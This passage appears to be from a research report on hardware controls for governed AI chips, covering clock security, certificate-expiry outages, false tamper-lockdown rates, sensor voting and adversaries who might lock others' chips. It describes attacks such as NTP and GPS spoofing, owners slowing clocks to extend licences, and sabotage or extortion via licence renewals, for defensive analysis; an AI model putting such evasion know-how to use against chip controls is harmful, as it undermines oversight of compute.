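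Because the clock drifts slowly, the chip can also detect false time. If it last confirmed the time 30 days ago, even a 100 ppm crystal should be off by no more than about four minutes, so the chip could safely reject a correction of several hours. This works only if the clock has kept running. If its battery dies, the clock may restart from a default date, and the chip has no record of how long the clock was stopped. The chip then has to accept a large correction, unless the same battery also powered the tamper circuit, in which case the keys are already lost.

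### Time from the network

Most computers correct their clocks over the internet from servers that use the Network Time Protocol (NTP). These servers can be wrong, as many administrators found on 19 November 2012, when two time servers at the US Naval Observatory went back about 12 years. Bambenek (2012), in *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set*, explained that a server had rebooted and somehow reverted to the year 2000. The observatory told a network operator that the error occurred between 21:07 and 21:59 UTC, in a reply posted in Guldenschuh (2012), *NTP issues from 11/19/2012*.

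The effects lasted longer for some organisations. Microsoft's Active Directory manages an organisation's accounts and computers through several servers that copy data to one another. Morowczynski (2012), in *Did Your Active Directory Domain Time Just Jump To The Year 2000?*, warned that after such a jump the servers might stop copying because they appeared to have been out of contact for too long. Administrators then had to choose a new time source and force the copying to resume. A contributor to *Year 2000?*, a thread on the time-nuts mailing list for clock enthusiasts, had seen reports of servers that needed restoring from backup. None of these accounts gives the number of machines affected.

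Better-configured machines ignored the error. One operator on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list (NANOG, 2012) had a server with enough other time sources to detect that both observatory servers were wrong. Two sources at the same institution were not enough, because they failed together. Morowczynski thought that most affected organisations had probably not set Windows to limit how far it may correct a clock.

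A clock that could not go backwards would have avoided this error too. Without that protection, an AI chip would have treated every current licence as not yet valid until its clock was correct again.

Attackers can also exploit NTP. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen, Brakke and Goldberg, 2015) showed that an attacker who could intercept NTP traffic could shift a computer's clock. It also showed that attackers elsewhere on the internet could stop some computers from synchronising, or shift their time. Software updates have since fixed some of these flaws, and an extension called Network Time Security (NTS) lets a computer check that a reply came from its chosen server.

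*Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) recommends NTS and three redundant time servers for a system whose signatures depend on the date, but the prototype used OpenBSD's built-in time software, which did not support NTS. NTS also relies on certificates, and a computer needs roughly the right time to check whether a certificate has expired. A chip that had completely lost track of time could therefore have trouble verifying the server that was supposed to correct its clock. Authentication also doesn't protect against a genuine server that gives the wrong time, as those at the observatory did.

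Securing the network connection does not protect a computer's clock if an attacker controls the computer itself. *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) examines the Precision Time Protocol, which synchronises machines more closely than NTP. Malicious code in the operating system could add a constant error, a slow drift or random noise to the clock without network defences detecting it. The same would apply to a governed chip that took its time from its host server. The owner could slow the clock to extend a licence, or someone who had hacked the server could push it forward to lock the chip.

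### Time from satellites

Navigation satellites broadcast precise time, which many systems use without an internet connection. The signals are very weak when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with false ones (spoofing). According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026), in 2007 people considered spoofing too difficult for amateurs, and a year later the laboratory's Todd Humphreys built the first publicly recognised spoofer. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, now thinks an amateur with the right equipment could do it.

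The firm's founder, Ken Munro, described the most relevant case in an interview with Reuters, published in The Star as *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024). During a spoofing incident, an airliner's clocks jumped forward by years, and it lost access to its encrypted communications. Munro said the aircraft was grounded for weeks but did not name the airline.

In what appears to be the same case, Pen Test Partners reported that engineers had to reinstall software on several systems, which took the aircraft out of service for two weeks. Restoring the genuine signal was not enough because many GPS receivers cannot move their clocks backwards. The firm also wrote that the aircraft's digital certificates had become "not even valid yet", but a forward clock jump should have made them look expired. The details are uncertain because the evidence comes from one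 security firm and an unnamed airline, but the case shows how brief interference can cause a long outage when a clock can only move forward.

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, authenticates its navigation messages, which makes spoofing harder, but a receiver must already know the approximate time to check them. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that first falsify the receiver's local time, for example through unauthenticated NTP, and then send it false satellite signals that pass the check. A chip that used NTP and Galileo as independent time sources could therefore be less protected than it seemed.

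Satellite time would be particularly awkward for AI chips. A metal enclosure would block the signal, so the antenna would have to be outside, where the owner could feed it false signals. One antenna would probably serve a whole building, so a single spoofer could change the time on every chip inside.

### Signed time and secure processors

A chip can get the time securely over an untrusted network by asking a trusted party to sign it. The chip sends a random number and receives a signed message containing that number and the current time, T. If the reply takes d seconds, the true time on arrival is between T and T + d. If the chip sets its clock to T, an attacker who delays the reply can make the clock slow by at most d and cannot make it fast. The chip can also reject any reply that takes longer than, say, ten seconds.

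Someone who stole the signing key could still sign a date in 2040. With three independent signers, the chip could use the middle of the three times. One dishonest signer could not push that time outside the range of the two honest ones, but two dishonest signers could make it false. If one signer was unreachable and the other two disagreed, the chip could not tell which was wrong, but it could wait, because its own clock, at 20 ppm, would take more than five years to drift by an hour. As long as that clock keeps running, the chip needs signed time far less often than it would need a new licence if each lasted for days.

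Researchers have mostly studied this problem in trusted execution environments such as Intel's SGX. Programs inside them often have to reach a clock through an operating system they do not trust. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on digital clocks, notes that a compromised operating system could delay the answers from SGX's trusted-time function. ARM's TrustZone has its own secure clock, but attackers can sometimes take over the software that manages it.

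Later versions of SGX let a protected program read the processor's time counter without going through the operating system, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025). A malicious hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can still falsify the counter. SGX also added AEX-Notify, which lets the program react when it is interrupted. Triad uses both features. When an interruption breaks a protected program's continuous measurement of time, the program requests the time from a peer on another machine, or from a remote time server if no peer can answer.

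The same study describes T3E, a system that gets its time from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many computers. To stop an attacker from freezing time by holding back messages, T3E lets the program use each timestamp only a limited number of times, then stalls it until a new one arrives. On an AI chip, a limit set too low could cause a false lockdown by stalling a busy chip that isn't under attack, but raising the limit would let an attacker delay time for longer. The right limit depends on the code, the workload and the hardware, so it could change whenever the owner starts a different job.

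A TPM's owner can also configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. A three-day licence would expire after about 54 hours at the fast extreme and about 107 hours at the slow extreme. A TPM under the owner's control would therefore be a poor clock for enforcing rules against that owner.

*TriHaRd* (2025) tries to make groups of protected clocks more resilient. Its experiments use three nodes, one malicious. The malicious node's counter jumps forward, and some of its messages are delayed. Comparing clocks helps if one node is faulty or hacked. But in a data centre, one owner controls all the machines, and anyone who took over the owner's management system might be able to falsify most of the clocks at once.

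### Expiry dates that people forgot

A system can also stop working when every clock is right, if somebody left the wrong expiry date in the software or failed to renew a certificate. In a survey by DigiCert (2026), more than a third of organisations said an expired certificate had caused a service outage in the past year. DigiCert sells certificates, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

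VMware's software runs many virtual machines on one computer. On 12 August 2008, its customers found that they could not start their virtual machines. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) traced this to an expiry date that developers had mistakenly left in the released version. Everyone who had installed the update was potentially affected. Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, understood that virtual machines already running would be fine, but that customers could not start new ones or move virtual machines between computers.

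VMware aimed to release a patch by six that evening, and express patches were later announced on VMware Communities, its customer forum. Until then, customers could set the clock back, but VMware warned that this might break databases, mail servers and other programs that needed the right time. VMware was also asked whether it could open a licensing back door within the hour, and replied that it had none.

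The Cisco failure of May 2023 resembles an AI chip lockdown more closely. Cisco's SD-WAN system uses central controllers to manage the routers that connect a company's sites. At 06:57 UTC on 9 May, a root certificate expired, affecting five models of its vEdge router. In an example Cisco published, a router reported its own certificate as expired even though it was valid until January 2038. Routers could lose contact with their controllers, but they could keep passing traffic until a timer ran out.

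Restarting a router reset the timer and left the router unable to rejoin the network, so Cisco told customers not to restart anything. Routers that had not restarted would reconnect automatically once customers updated the controllers. For a router that had already restarted, somebody had to connect to it by a separate route, set its clock back to 5 May, wait for it to recover its identity and then correct the clock. Customers on Cisco Community (2023) reported that fixed software was available by 11 May. One was worried about the link between two data centres and thought it might be necessary to notify a US banking regulator. Cisco's account does not include the number of routers affected.

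In both cases, customers could recover by setting the clock back. A governed chip would have to forbid that, so its owner would need new software or a signed correction from a trusted party, and the chip would have to be able to accept either one while locked. This could fail if the chip needed the expired certificate to verify the correction.

Forgotten expiry dates are a particular risk for long-lived hardware. In March 2025, many Chromecast media players became largely unusable when a certificate expired after ten years in service (IoT Insider, *Chromecast certificate outage is the tip of the iceberg*). Cisco also warns that a root certificate in its firewall management product expires 3,650 days after Cisco built the software version that was first installed. If a customer installed an old version, the certificate would expire sooner than they might expect, and it would expire on the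 same day on every system that started with that version.

But expiry need not stop a machine. The certificates behind Secure Boot on Windows computers, issued in 2011, began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), computers without the new certificates still start normally and receive ordinary updates, but they cannot get new protections for the early stages of startup. Cisco had a separate problem with expired device-identity certificates, and changed its software to accept a genuine certificate whatever its date.

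AI chip makers could also issue certificates that never expire if the certificates only identify the chip, since a chip's identity does not change. Licences would still have to expire, because the authoriser could not stop a chip by withholding renewal if its licence were permanent.

### Counting operations instead

Petrie's off-switch counts operations rather than time, so nobody can lock it by spoofing a satellite or corrupting a time server, and it has no clock battery to run down. The blocks check only the signature, so the authoriser's keys can keep working after any certificate's expiry date.

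A count also limits total computation, the quantity that matters most in many proposed rules, but it cannot make a chip stop on a particular day. An allowance that covers three days at full load could last 72 days if the chip stays switched on but works for only one hour a day. A chip without a clock also cannot enforce a monthly limit by itself, detect whether a three-month update is overdue, or certify that a training run took place before a treaty came into force.

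The authoriser can supply some of this by keeping the calendar itself. To enforce a deadline of 1 July, it could refuse licences after that date to any chip without the required update. A busy chip would stop within days and an idle one much later, but neither could do more computation than its remaining allowance permitted. With this arrangement, a false date on the authoriser's clock could stop renewals for every chip. But that clock would be easier to protect, because the authoriser could compare many time sources and have staff investigate any sudden change.

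Counting also depends on how often chips restart, because Petrie's licence allowance returns to zero at power-on. Google Cloud's *Known issues* warns that firmware faults in Nvidia's B200 can interrupt work on machines that have been running for more than 65 days, and recommends resetting the GPUs at least every 60 days. Google does not say whether a time counter causes the faults, and they are not a lockdown in the sense used here. But to follow that advice, a site with 10,000 such GPUs would have to reset about 167 a day. If a reset also cleared the licence allowance, each one would have to reach the authoriser before working again.

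## How often a fleet would lock falsely

No maker or operator appears to have published a field rate for false tamper trips in HSMs or accelerators, so any estimate for a governed fleet depends on assumptions. Records of ordinary accelerator failures, and of industrial safety equipment shutting down plants by mistake, help show whether those assumptions are reasonable.

### What makers and operators do publish

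HSM makers publish reliability figures, but these cover all hardware faults and do not show how many were tamper trips. The product page for Entrust's *nShield 5S* lists a mean time between failures of 1,702,841 hours, or about 194 years, which means that about 0.5% of cards would fail each year. Entrust calculated this for 25 °C with a standard prediction method, not from service records. Such predictions can be optimistic. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites studies of disks and memory chips that found real failure rates well above makers' specifications.

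Payment terminals might be a better source, because shops use many of them and often drop them. Bank of America's *SP30 PIN Pad Tamper Error* (2025) warns merchants that a fall, a cracked shell, a missing screw or extreme heat or cold can trigger a PIN pad's protections, and that the merchant must then replace it. O'Shea's *Best practice to maintain the performance of your Adyen terminals* names the tamper state and failure to power on as the two main reasons for replacing a terminal. Neither gives a rate, but payment companies may have the data, since Visa Acceptance's *replacementReason* lists "Tampered" and "Suspected Tampering" among the reasons they can record for a replacement.

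### Independent trips

If each of the N chips in a fleet has an independent chance r of locking falsely in a given year, the expected number of false lockdowns is N × r a year. Assuming 100,000 chips and a rate of 0.1%, the fleet would have an average of 100 false lockdowns a year, or one every 3.65 days.

| Yearly rate per chip (assumed) | Lockdowns a year among 100,000 chips | Average time between them |
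|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 10 | 36.5 days |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.65 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |

Putting 72 chips in one enclosure, as a rack-sized design would, could leave the average number of falsely locked chips unchanged or multiply it by 72. A fleet of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,389 such enclosures. If each enclosure tripped at the same rate as a single-chip enclosure, 0.1% a year, there would be about 1.4 trips a year. Each would lock 72 chips, so the average would still be 100 locked chips a year. But if every chip kept its own sensors and any of them could trip the whole enclosure, there would be about 100 trips and 7,200 locked chips a year. A real rack would probably fall somewhere in between, because it has more wall area and more sensors than a single-chip enclosure, but perhaps not 72 times more.

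The spare accelerators that Petrie and Aarne suggest putting inside large enclosures would not help here, because they would lock with the rest.

A false lockdown can also stop chips that have not locked. Most large training jobs need every GPU to work at the same time, so if one fails, all of them go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes up to ten minutes on a 100,000-GPU cluster at Meta. With 100 false lockdowns a year, a job that used the whole fleet would lose up to about 17 hours, or 0.2% of its time, plus the work done since the last checkpoint each time.

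Seventeen hours of interruptions on 100,000 chips would waste about 1.7 million chip-hours. That is about 50 times the 34,000 chip-hours that the locked chips themselves would miss if each took two weeks to restore (an assumption). Grouping the chips into enclosures of 72 would reduce the lost computing time if 0.1% of enclosures tripped each year, because the job would stop only once or twice a year instead of 100 times. However, the operator would need 72 replacement chips at once.

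Salpekar and colleagues made training less fragile by dividing the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, its group goes offline while the others continue training. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three.

### Ordinary accelerator failures

Operators of large clusters already deal with far more than 100 interruptions a year. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is one every three hours, or about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every half hour. *MCCL* (2026) cites a separate estimate that failures in the links between GPUs and network switches alone would probably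 end a job on 100,000 GPUs within its first half hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

Meta's newer data come from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server had eight GPUs, a 100,000-GPU cluster would be interrupted every 50 minutes. But they put the interval at that scale at 18 minutes and do not explain the difference. Failures may increase faster than the number of GPUs, or the servers may have fewer than eight GPUs each.

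The table compares these figures with two others from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), one for Meta's earlier OPT-175B model and one for a cluster of 3,000 GPUs. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

| Cluster | Reported interruptions | Interruptions a year per 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 GPUs | One every 14 hours (measured) | 63 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days (measured) | 17 |
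| 3,000-GPU cluster, at its best | One every 56.6 hours (measured) | 5 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers (measured) | 10, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes (estimated) | 29 |

A false lockdown rate of 0.1% a year would add 0.1 to the last column, an increase of 0.3% to 1% over Meta's newer figures. Even a rate of 1% a year would add only 3% to 10%.

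The comparison makes false lockdowns look less disruptive than they would be, because many ordinary interruptions are easy to fix. At Meta, restarting the server cleared most kernel faults (failures in the core of the operating system), and automated systems dealt with many other problems. Some failures take longer to resolve. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. Lockdowns that erased keys or destroyed circuits would all take longer to resolve too.

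Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a 1–2% rise in cost would be a significant burden, which suggests how many false lockdowns an operator could accept. Suppose every false lockdown destroys a chip and the operator keeps its chips for four years. If 0.25% of them locked falsely each year, the operator would have to replace about 1% over that time. The replacements alone would account for much of a 1% rise in cost, before counting the sensors, the guarantee processor or the lost training time. At 0.1% a year, the operator would replace 0.4%.

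Meta's breakdown of interruptions contains the closest thing to a measured false-trip rate on accelerators. Salpekar and colleagues attributed one of 678 interruptions to a GPU's "thermal interface + sensor". Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is a rate of about 0.015% a year, or 15 events a year in a fleet of 100,000. This is weak evidence because a single event gives little information about the long-run rate, the fault may have been in the material that carries heat away from the chip rather than the sensor, and an ordinary thermal sensor does not have to detect tampering.

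The failures were also unevenly spread. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days. *AIReSim* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small proportion of servers caused most of the systematic failures, which come from persistent defects rather than chance. If tamper sensors varied in the same way, a few badly calibrated enclosures might cause most of the false trips. Operators could find and remove those enclosures, provided the trips were recoverable. New designs would probably trip falsely more often at first, since *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on accelerators early in their life.

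### Letting sensors vote

Oil and gas engineers have a well-developed theory of false trips, because a valve that closes without cause can halt a whole platform. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish a spurious operation, in which one component acts without cause, from a spurious trip of the protective system and a spurious shutdown of the plant. In an AI cluster, the equivalents would be a false sensor signal, a locked chip and a halted training job.

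IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, classes a spurious activation as a "safe failure" because the plant ends up in a safe state, while OREDA, a reliability database for the oil industry, classes it as critical because production stops. A regulator and an owner could disagree about a falsely locked AI chip for the same reasons.

*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, shows how the false-trip rate depends on the number of sensors that must agree. If each of three sensors gives false signals at a yearly rate of r, and any one of them can trip the system, the false-trip rate is 3r per year. Petrie and Aarne's proposal works this way, since it lets each tamper sensor trigger the response independently.

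If two of the three must agree, a false trip takes two coincident errors:

1. One of the three sensors gives a false signal. This happens at a rate of 3r.
2. The signal persists for a time t, measured in years.
3. During that time, one of the other two also gives a false signal. The chance of this is about 2rt.

Multiplying these gives 6r²t. For sensors that fail independently, this is usually tiny. But some causes, such as a hot room or a software bug, affect all the sensors at once. If a fraction b of each sensor's false signals comes from shared causes, they add about b × r to the rate, whatever the number of votes required. (The full formula also multiplies r by 1 − b in the independent part, which makes little difference here.)

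The table uses assumed values throughout: r is 1% a year, t is one day and b is 5%.

| Sensors that must agree | False trips a year from independent errors, per 100,000 chips | False trips a year from shared causes, per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3,000 | Included in the 3,000 |
| Two of three | 0.16 | 50 |
| All three | 0.000002 | 50 |

Two-of-three voting cuts the total number of false locks from 3,000 to 50. Shared causes produce about 300 times as many of the remaining false locks as independent errors do, so the reduction is much smaller than it would be if only independent errors occurred. Requiring all three sensors to agree barely lowers the total further. Voting also reduces security somewhat, because a thief would no longer have to defeat every sensor.

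An r of 1% a year is not far from what some industrial equipment achieves. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, drew on more than three billion operating hours of equipment on oil and gas facilities. They estimated that shutdown valves have two "safe" failures per million hours, or 1.75% a year, including closures without cause. Valves are mechanical and exposed to salt air and dirty fluids, so a sensor on a chip could easily do better. Still, at the valves' safe-failure rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 1,750 lockdowns a year.

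The assumed value of b may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommended shared-cause fractions of 11–20%, depending on the type of equipment, where an industry handbook had previously used 5–7%. For fire detectors, gas detectors and process sensors, the new figure was 15%. In the example above, 15% would mean 150 false trips a year instead of 50. The fractions varied greatly between installations, and some installations had no shared failures in certain types of equipment.

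Those measurements concern equipment that failed to act when it should have, so they may not apply to false trips, which Lundteigen and Rausand warn can have different causes. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

The value of t matters just as much, and one day may be too short for a sealed chip. A technician can replace a sensor that is stuck in alarm on an oil platform, but not one inside an enclosure that must stay closed. With the other values unchanged, independent errors would cause as many lockdowns as shared causes if false signals persisted for about ten months. If a stuck sensor never recovered during a chip's four-year life, about 450 of 100,000 chips would lock because two of their sensors had failed independently, compared with about 200 from shared causes. Voting would then work much less well than the table suggests,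 unless the chip could recognise a broken sensor and ignore it.

Voting also does little to prevent lockdowns caused by real but harmless disturbances. Lundteigen and Rausand contrast a fire detector set off by reflected sunlight with one set off by the flame of a welding torch. The torch's flame is real, so several detectors might detect it. Likewise, three thermometers in a cold delivery van would all correctly register the cold.

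A system may also shut down because it detects that its own protection has failed, as when an HSM erases its keys because the battery has died. Lundteigen and Rausand count these shutdowns separately. Better self-tests can therefore cause more false lockdowns, since they find more faults that the device must treat as dangerous. All these formulas are approximations, and a later paper, *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, identifies weaknesses in some of them and develops them further.

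### Ten thousand blocks that must all work

Petrie's embedded off-switch resembles a system in which any one of thousands of sensors can trigger a lockdown. If a chip has 10,000 security blocks and needs all of them to work properly, it will lock falsely about 10,000 times as often as a single block fails. To keep the chip's rate at 0.1% a year, each block could fail only once in ten million years on average. A fleet of 100,000 chips would have a billion blocks, and an average of 100 of them would still fail each year.

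Petrie estimates that each security block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy only roughly 0.5% of a chip like the H100. "Faulty GPU compute" accounted for 7.4% of the interruptions in Meta's breakdown, or between 0.8 and 2.2 a year per 100 GPUs, depending on which of its two overall rates is right. If the blocks' transistors failed as often as the others on the chip, about 0.5% of those faults would fall within the blocks, causing about four to eleven false lockdowns a year in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs. This is a rough inference, since nobody has built the blocks.

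Licence renewals are a greater concern because they do not become more reliable as the circuits shrink. At two licences a day per block, the chip would need 7.3 million successful renewals a year. To keep a chip's yearly chance of locking from this cause below 0.1%, no more than about one renewal in seven billion could fail permanently.

Retries make this feasible if attempts fail independently. If one attempt in 1,000 fails, about 0.7% of chips would lock each year with three attempts per renewal, and 0.0007% with four. But in a network outage every attempt fails for the same reason, so extra retries help only if the licence outlasts the outage. A design fault in the blocks would have a similar effect, because all 10,000 copies on every chip would contain it.

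### How little a trial can prove

A manufacturer could estimate the false-trip rate by running a batch of chips and counting the false trips. If the true rate is r and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing none in T device-years is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when rT is about 3. A trial with no trips therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T.

| Rate to rule out | Device-years needed, with no trips | Lockdowns a year at that rate, among 100,000 chips |
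|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 300,000 | 1 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a manufacturer would have to run 30,000 chips for a year without a false trip. A design with a true rate of 1 in 30,000 a year is well below the target, but it would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one false trip in a trial of this size. After one trip, the manufacturer would need about 47,000 device-years in total to support the same claim.

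Published research has not tested anything near this scale. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) used radio waves to detect a needle entering a server's case. Its main long-term test ran for ten days on one server, while the processor load alternated between 0 and 100% about every three hours. The radio response changed with the load, so the study first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. It then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with no false alarms.

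Ten days on one server is 0.027 device-years. A trial of that length with no false alarms could rule out only rates above about 110 per server per year. This test did not establish even that limit, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold afterwards so that none of the normal readings would cross it. The experiment tested whether radio could detect a probe, and it gives almost no information about how often a deployed sensor would trip falsely.

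A manufacturer could shorten the trial by using more chips. Testing 120,000 chips for three months also gives 30,000 device-years, but it would not reveal a battery that fails in its fourth year or a sensor that drifts with age. If all the chips were in one building, the test would also cover only that building's weather, power faults and technicians.

Shared events are even harder to rule out. If one fault would lock every chip at a site, the whole site counts as one device. To show with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once every ten years per site, a manufacturer would need 30 site-years without one, such as ten sites running for three years.

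### How many alarms would be real

When a tamper alarm goes off, the chance that someone has attacked the chip depends on how common attacks are, as well as on how good the sensors are. Let a be the number of attacks a year in the fleet, d the fraction that the sensors detect and f the number of false alarms. The fraction of alarms that are real is then:

real alarms / all alarms = da / (da + f)

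Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet of 100,000 chips has 100 false trips a year and one attack every ten years, and that the sensors detect every attack. Over ten years there would be 1,000 false trips and one genuine one. Making the sensors more sensitive could not improve this ratio, because they already catch every attack. The operator would have to reduce the false trips.

Treating every alarm as proof of tampering would therefore punish about 1,000 innocent owners for each guilty one. Ignoring alarms would be risky too. If 100 false trips were expected each year, most years would have between 80 and 120, so an owner who broke into ten chips and blamed a faulty sensor would not stand out. Lundteigen and Rausand list loss of confidence among the harms of false alarms in industrial plants, and staff who had cleared several hundred false alarms might not look closely at the next one.

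A second check would greatly help inspectors tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose they had a test that cleared 99% of false alarms and never cleared a real one. Ten of the 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside the real one, raising the chance that a remaining alarm was genuine from one in 1,000 to one in 11. Another test of the same quality would raise it to about 91%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. Such tests might be hard to design for an enclosure that nobody is allowed to open.

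The ratio would also differ between places. Among chips seized from smugglers, attacks might be much more common than sensor faults. If a group of chips had 900 attacks and 100 false alarms a year, and the sensors detected every attack, nine alarms in ten would be real. An inspector should therefore interpret the same alarm differently in a guarded data centre and in a warehouse on a smuggling route.

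### Why the average misleads

Very different fleets could average 100 locked chips a year. Each row of this table has that average for 100,000 chips, or 0.1% a year.

| What locks together | Chips locked each time | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 3.65 days |
| A rack | 72 | 8.6 months |
| A site | 10,000 | 100 years |
| The whole fleet | 100,000 | 1,000 years |

In the first case, false lockdown is a routine maintenance problem. The number of trips would vary little from year to year, and an operator that began each year with 130 spare chips would run out in about one year in 600. Staff would see the problem twice a week and learn how to handle it. An operator whose whole site might lock once in a century would have no such practice, and could not afford to keep 10,000 spare chips.

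Shared causes of failure are common in the systems a governed fleet would depend on. ICANN replaced four HSMs because their batteries might all fail at about the same time. At Meta, a firmware bug put storage drives into a read-only mode and contributed to a growing number of interruptions. Although the bug didn't involve tamper sensors, it shows how one mistake in widely used firmware can affect machines across an accelerator fleet. An expired root certificate or a lost signing key could lock even more chips at once.

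Even if such an event is rare, it can lock more chips on average than all the independent trips combined. Suppose a faulty update locks the whole fleet once every 20 years on average. That averages 5,000 locked chips a year, 50 times as many as the independent trips, although most years would have no such event. Over a four-year chip life, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Spare chips would not help if they had received the same update.

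## Who could gain from locking other people's chips

A saboteur can choose whose chips to lock and when, whereas accidents happen at random. Locking a rack in the last week of a training run does its owner far more harm than locking it while it is idle, so average rates of accidental lockdown are a poor guide to the harm from deliberate lockdowns.

Published threat models mostly concern adversaries who want to get around the controls on chips. Petrie takes as the main adversary a well-funded private group, with perhaps a billion dollars, that wants to unlock chips in secret. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states, according to their ability to get around the controls. Adversaries who want to lock other people's chips have different aims and face different obstacles. The table below compares six such adversaries. Its entries are inferences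 from the designs, since there has not yet been a governed fleet to attack.

| Adversary | Access needed | Chips one action could reach | Could the victim recover? | Ease of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Network links, the authoriser's systems or the supply chain | A site or a whole fleet | Usually, unless the attack destroys keys or circuits | Hard |
| Competitor | Rented computing time, a bribed employee or a hacked building system | A rack or a site | Usually | Moderate, as few firms would benefit |
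| Extortionist | The operator's or authoriser's computers | A site or a whole fleet | Yes, if the attacker wants to be paid | The attack is obvious, but not who did it |
| Insider | Comes with the job | A rack for a technician, a fleet for an administrator at the authoriser | Depends on the job | Logs shorten the list of suspects, but sabotage can look like a mistake |
| Party that helped design the hardware | A hidden flaw, added years earlier | Every chip of that design | Perhaps not | Hard, as the flaw may look like an honest error |
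| Owner staging a false alarm | Complete physical control | As many as the owner will sacrifice | The owner chooses | Hard for one chip, easier for many |

### Rival states and competitors

A rival state might want to set back another country's AI work for a few weeks during a crisis without openly attacking it. Tampering with chips one at a time would be slow. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. Locking a chip takes less skill than unlocking it, but somebody still has to reach each enclosure. A state would do better to attack something that many chips share, such as the factory, the authoriser or the links that carry licences.

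A state could reach the most chips by compromising their production. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture, because it would affect an entire production run. Ansari is describing a backdoor that defeats the controls, but the same access would let a state hide one that triggers them.

A competitor has less money and more to fear from the courts. It may also need to do much less, since delaying one rival model by a week could be worth a lot. Investigators would start with a short list of firms that stood to gain, though motive alone would not prove that a firm was responsible.

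A competitor could also persuade the authoriser to delay a newcomer's licences, which would require no hacking. Ansari warns that central control over computing could let established AI firms capture the regulator. Such a delay would not count as a false lockdown if the authoriser had the power to refuse the licences, even if the decision was unfair.

### Extortionists and insiders

An extortionist needs to be able to undo the damage, or the victim has no reason to pay. Threatening to erase keys is therefore more useful than erasing them at the start. Blocking licence renewals would suit extortion better. The chips would keep running on their remaining allowance, the victim would have until the end of the grace period to pay, and the attacker could let the renewals through once the money arrived.

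The most valuable target would be the authoriser's signing keys. If criminals encrypted the only copies, they could demand a ransom for every chip that depended on those keys. The separate backups that Petrie recommends would remove this threat unless the criminals could reach them too. An extortionist with no lasting access could still lock one rack and threaten to lock the rest. The operator might pay because it could not tell whether the threat was real.

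Insiders differ mainly in what their jobs give them access to. A technician could damage one enclosure and blame a slipped tool or a badly timed battery change. An administrator at the authoriser might be able to stop renewals for a whole fleet. If several parties must all sign each licence, a dishonest employee at any one of them could do the same.

### A partner who helped design the chip

If rival states agreed to govern AI chips together, they might have to trust hardware the other side had helped build. In *Part III* of the flexHEG study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how a partner could hide a weakness. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and expect such flaws to be even harder to find in physical defences, where the science is less established than in cryptography.

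One proposal is to pass everything through two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc of countries. If the processors gave different outputs, the device would lock. This would stop either bloc from secretly letting its own chips break the rules. It would also seem to let either bloc lock any chip, because its processor would only have to give a wrong answer.

Under another proposal, each bloc would design protections for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for the enclosure, since each bloc would want to design one that the other could not break. They reject it for the guarantee processor because the designing bloc could deliberately put flaws in the licence mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips.

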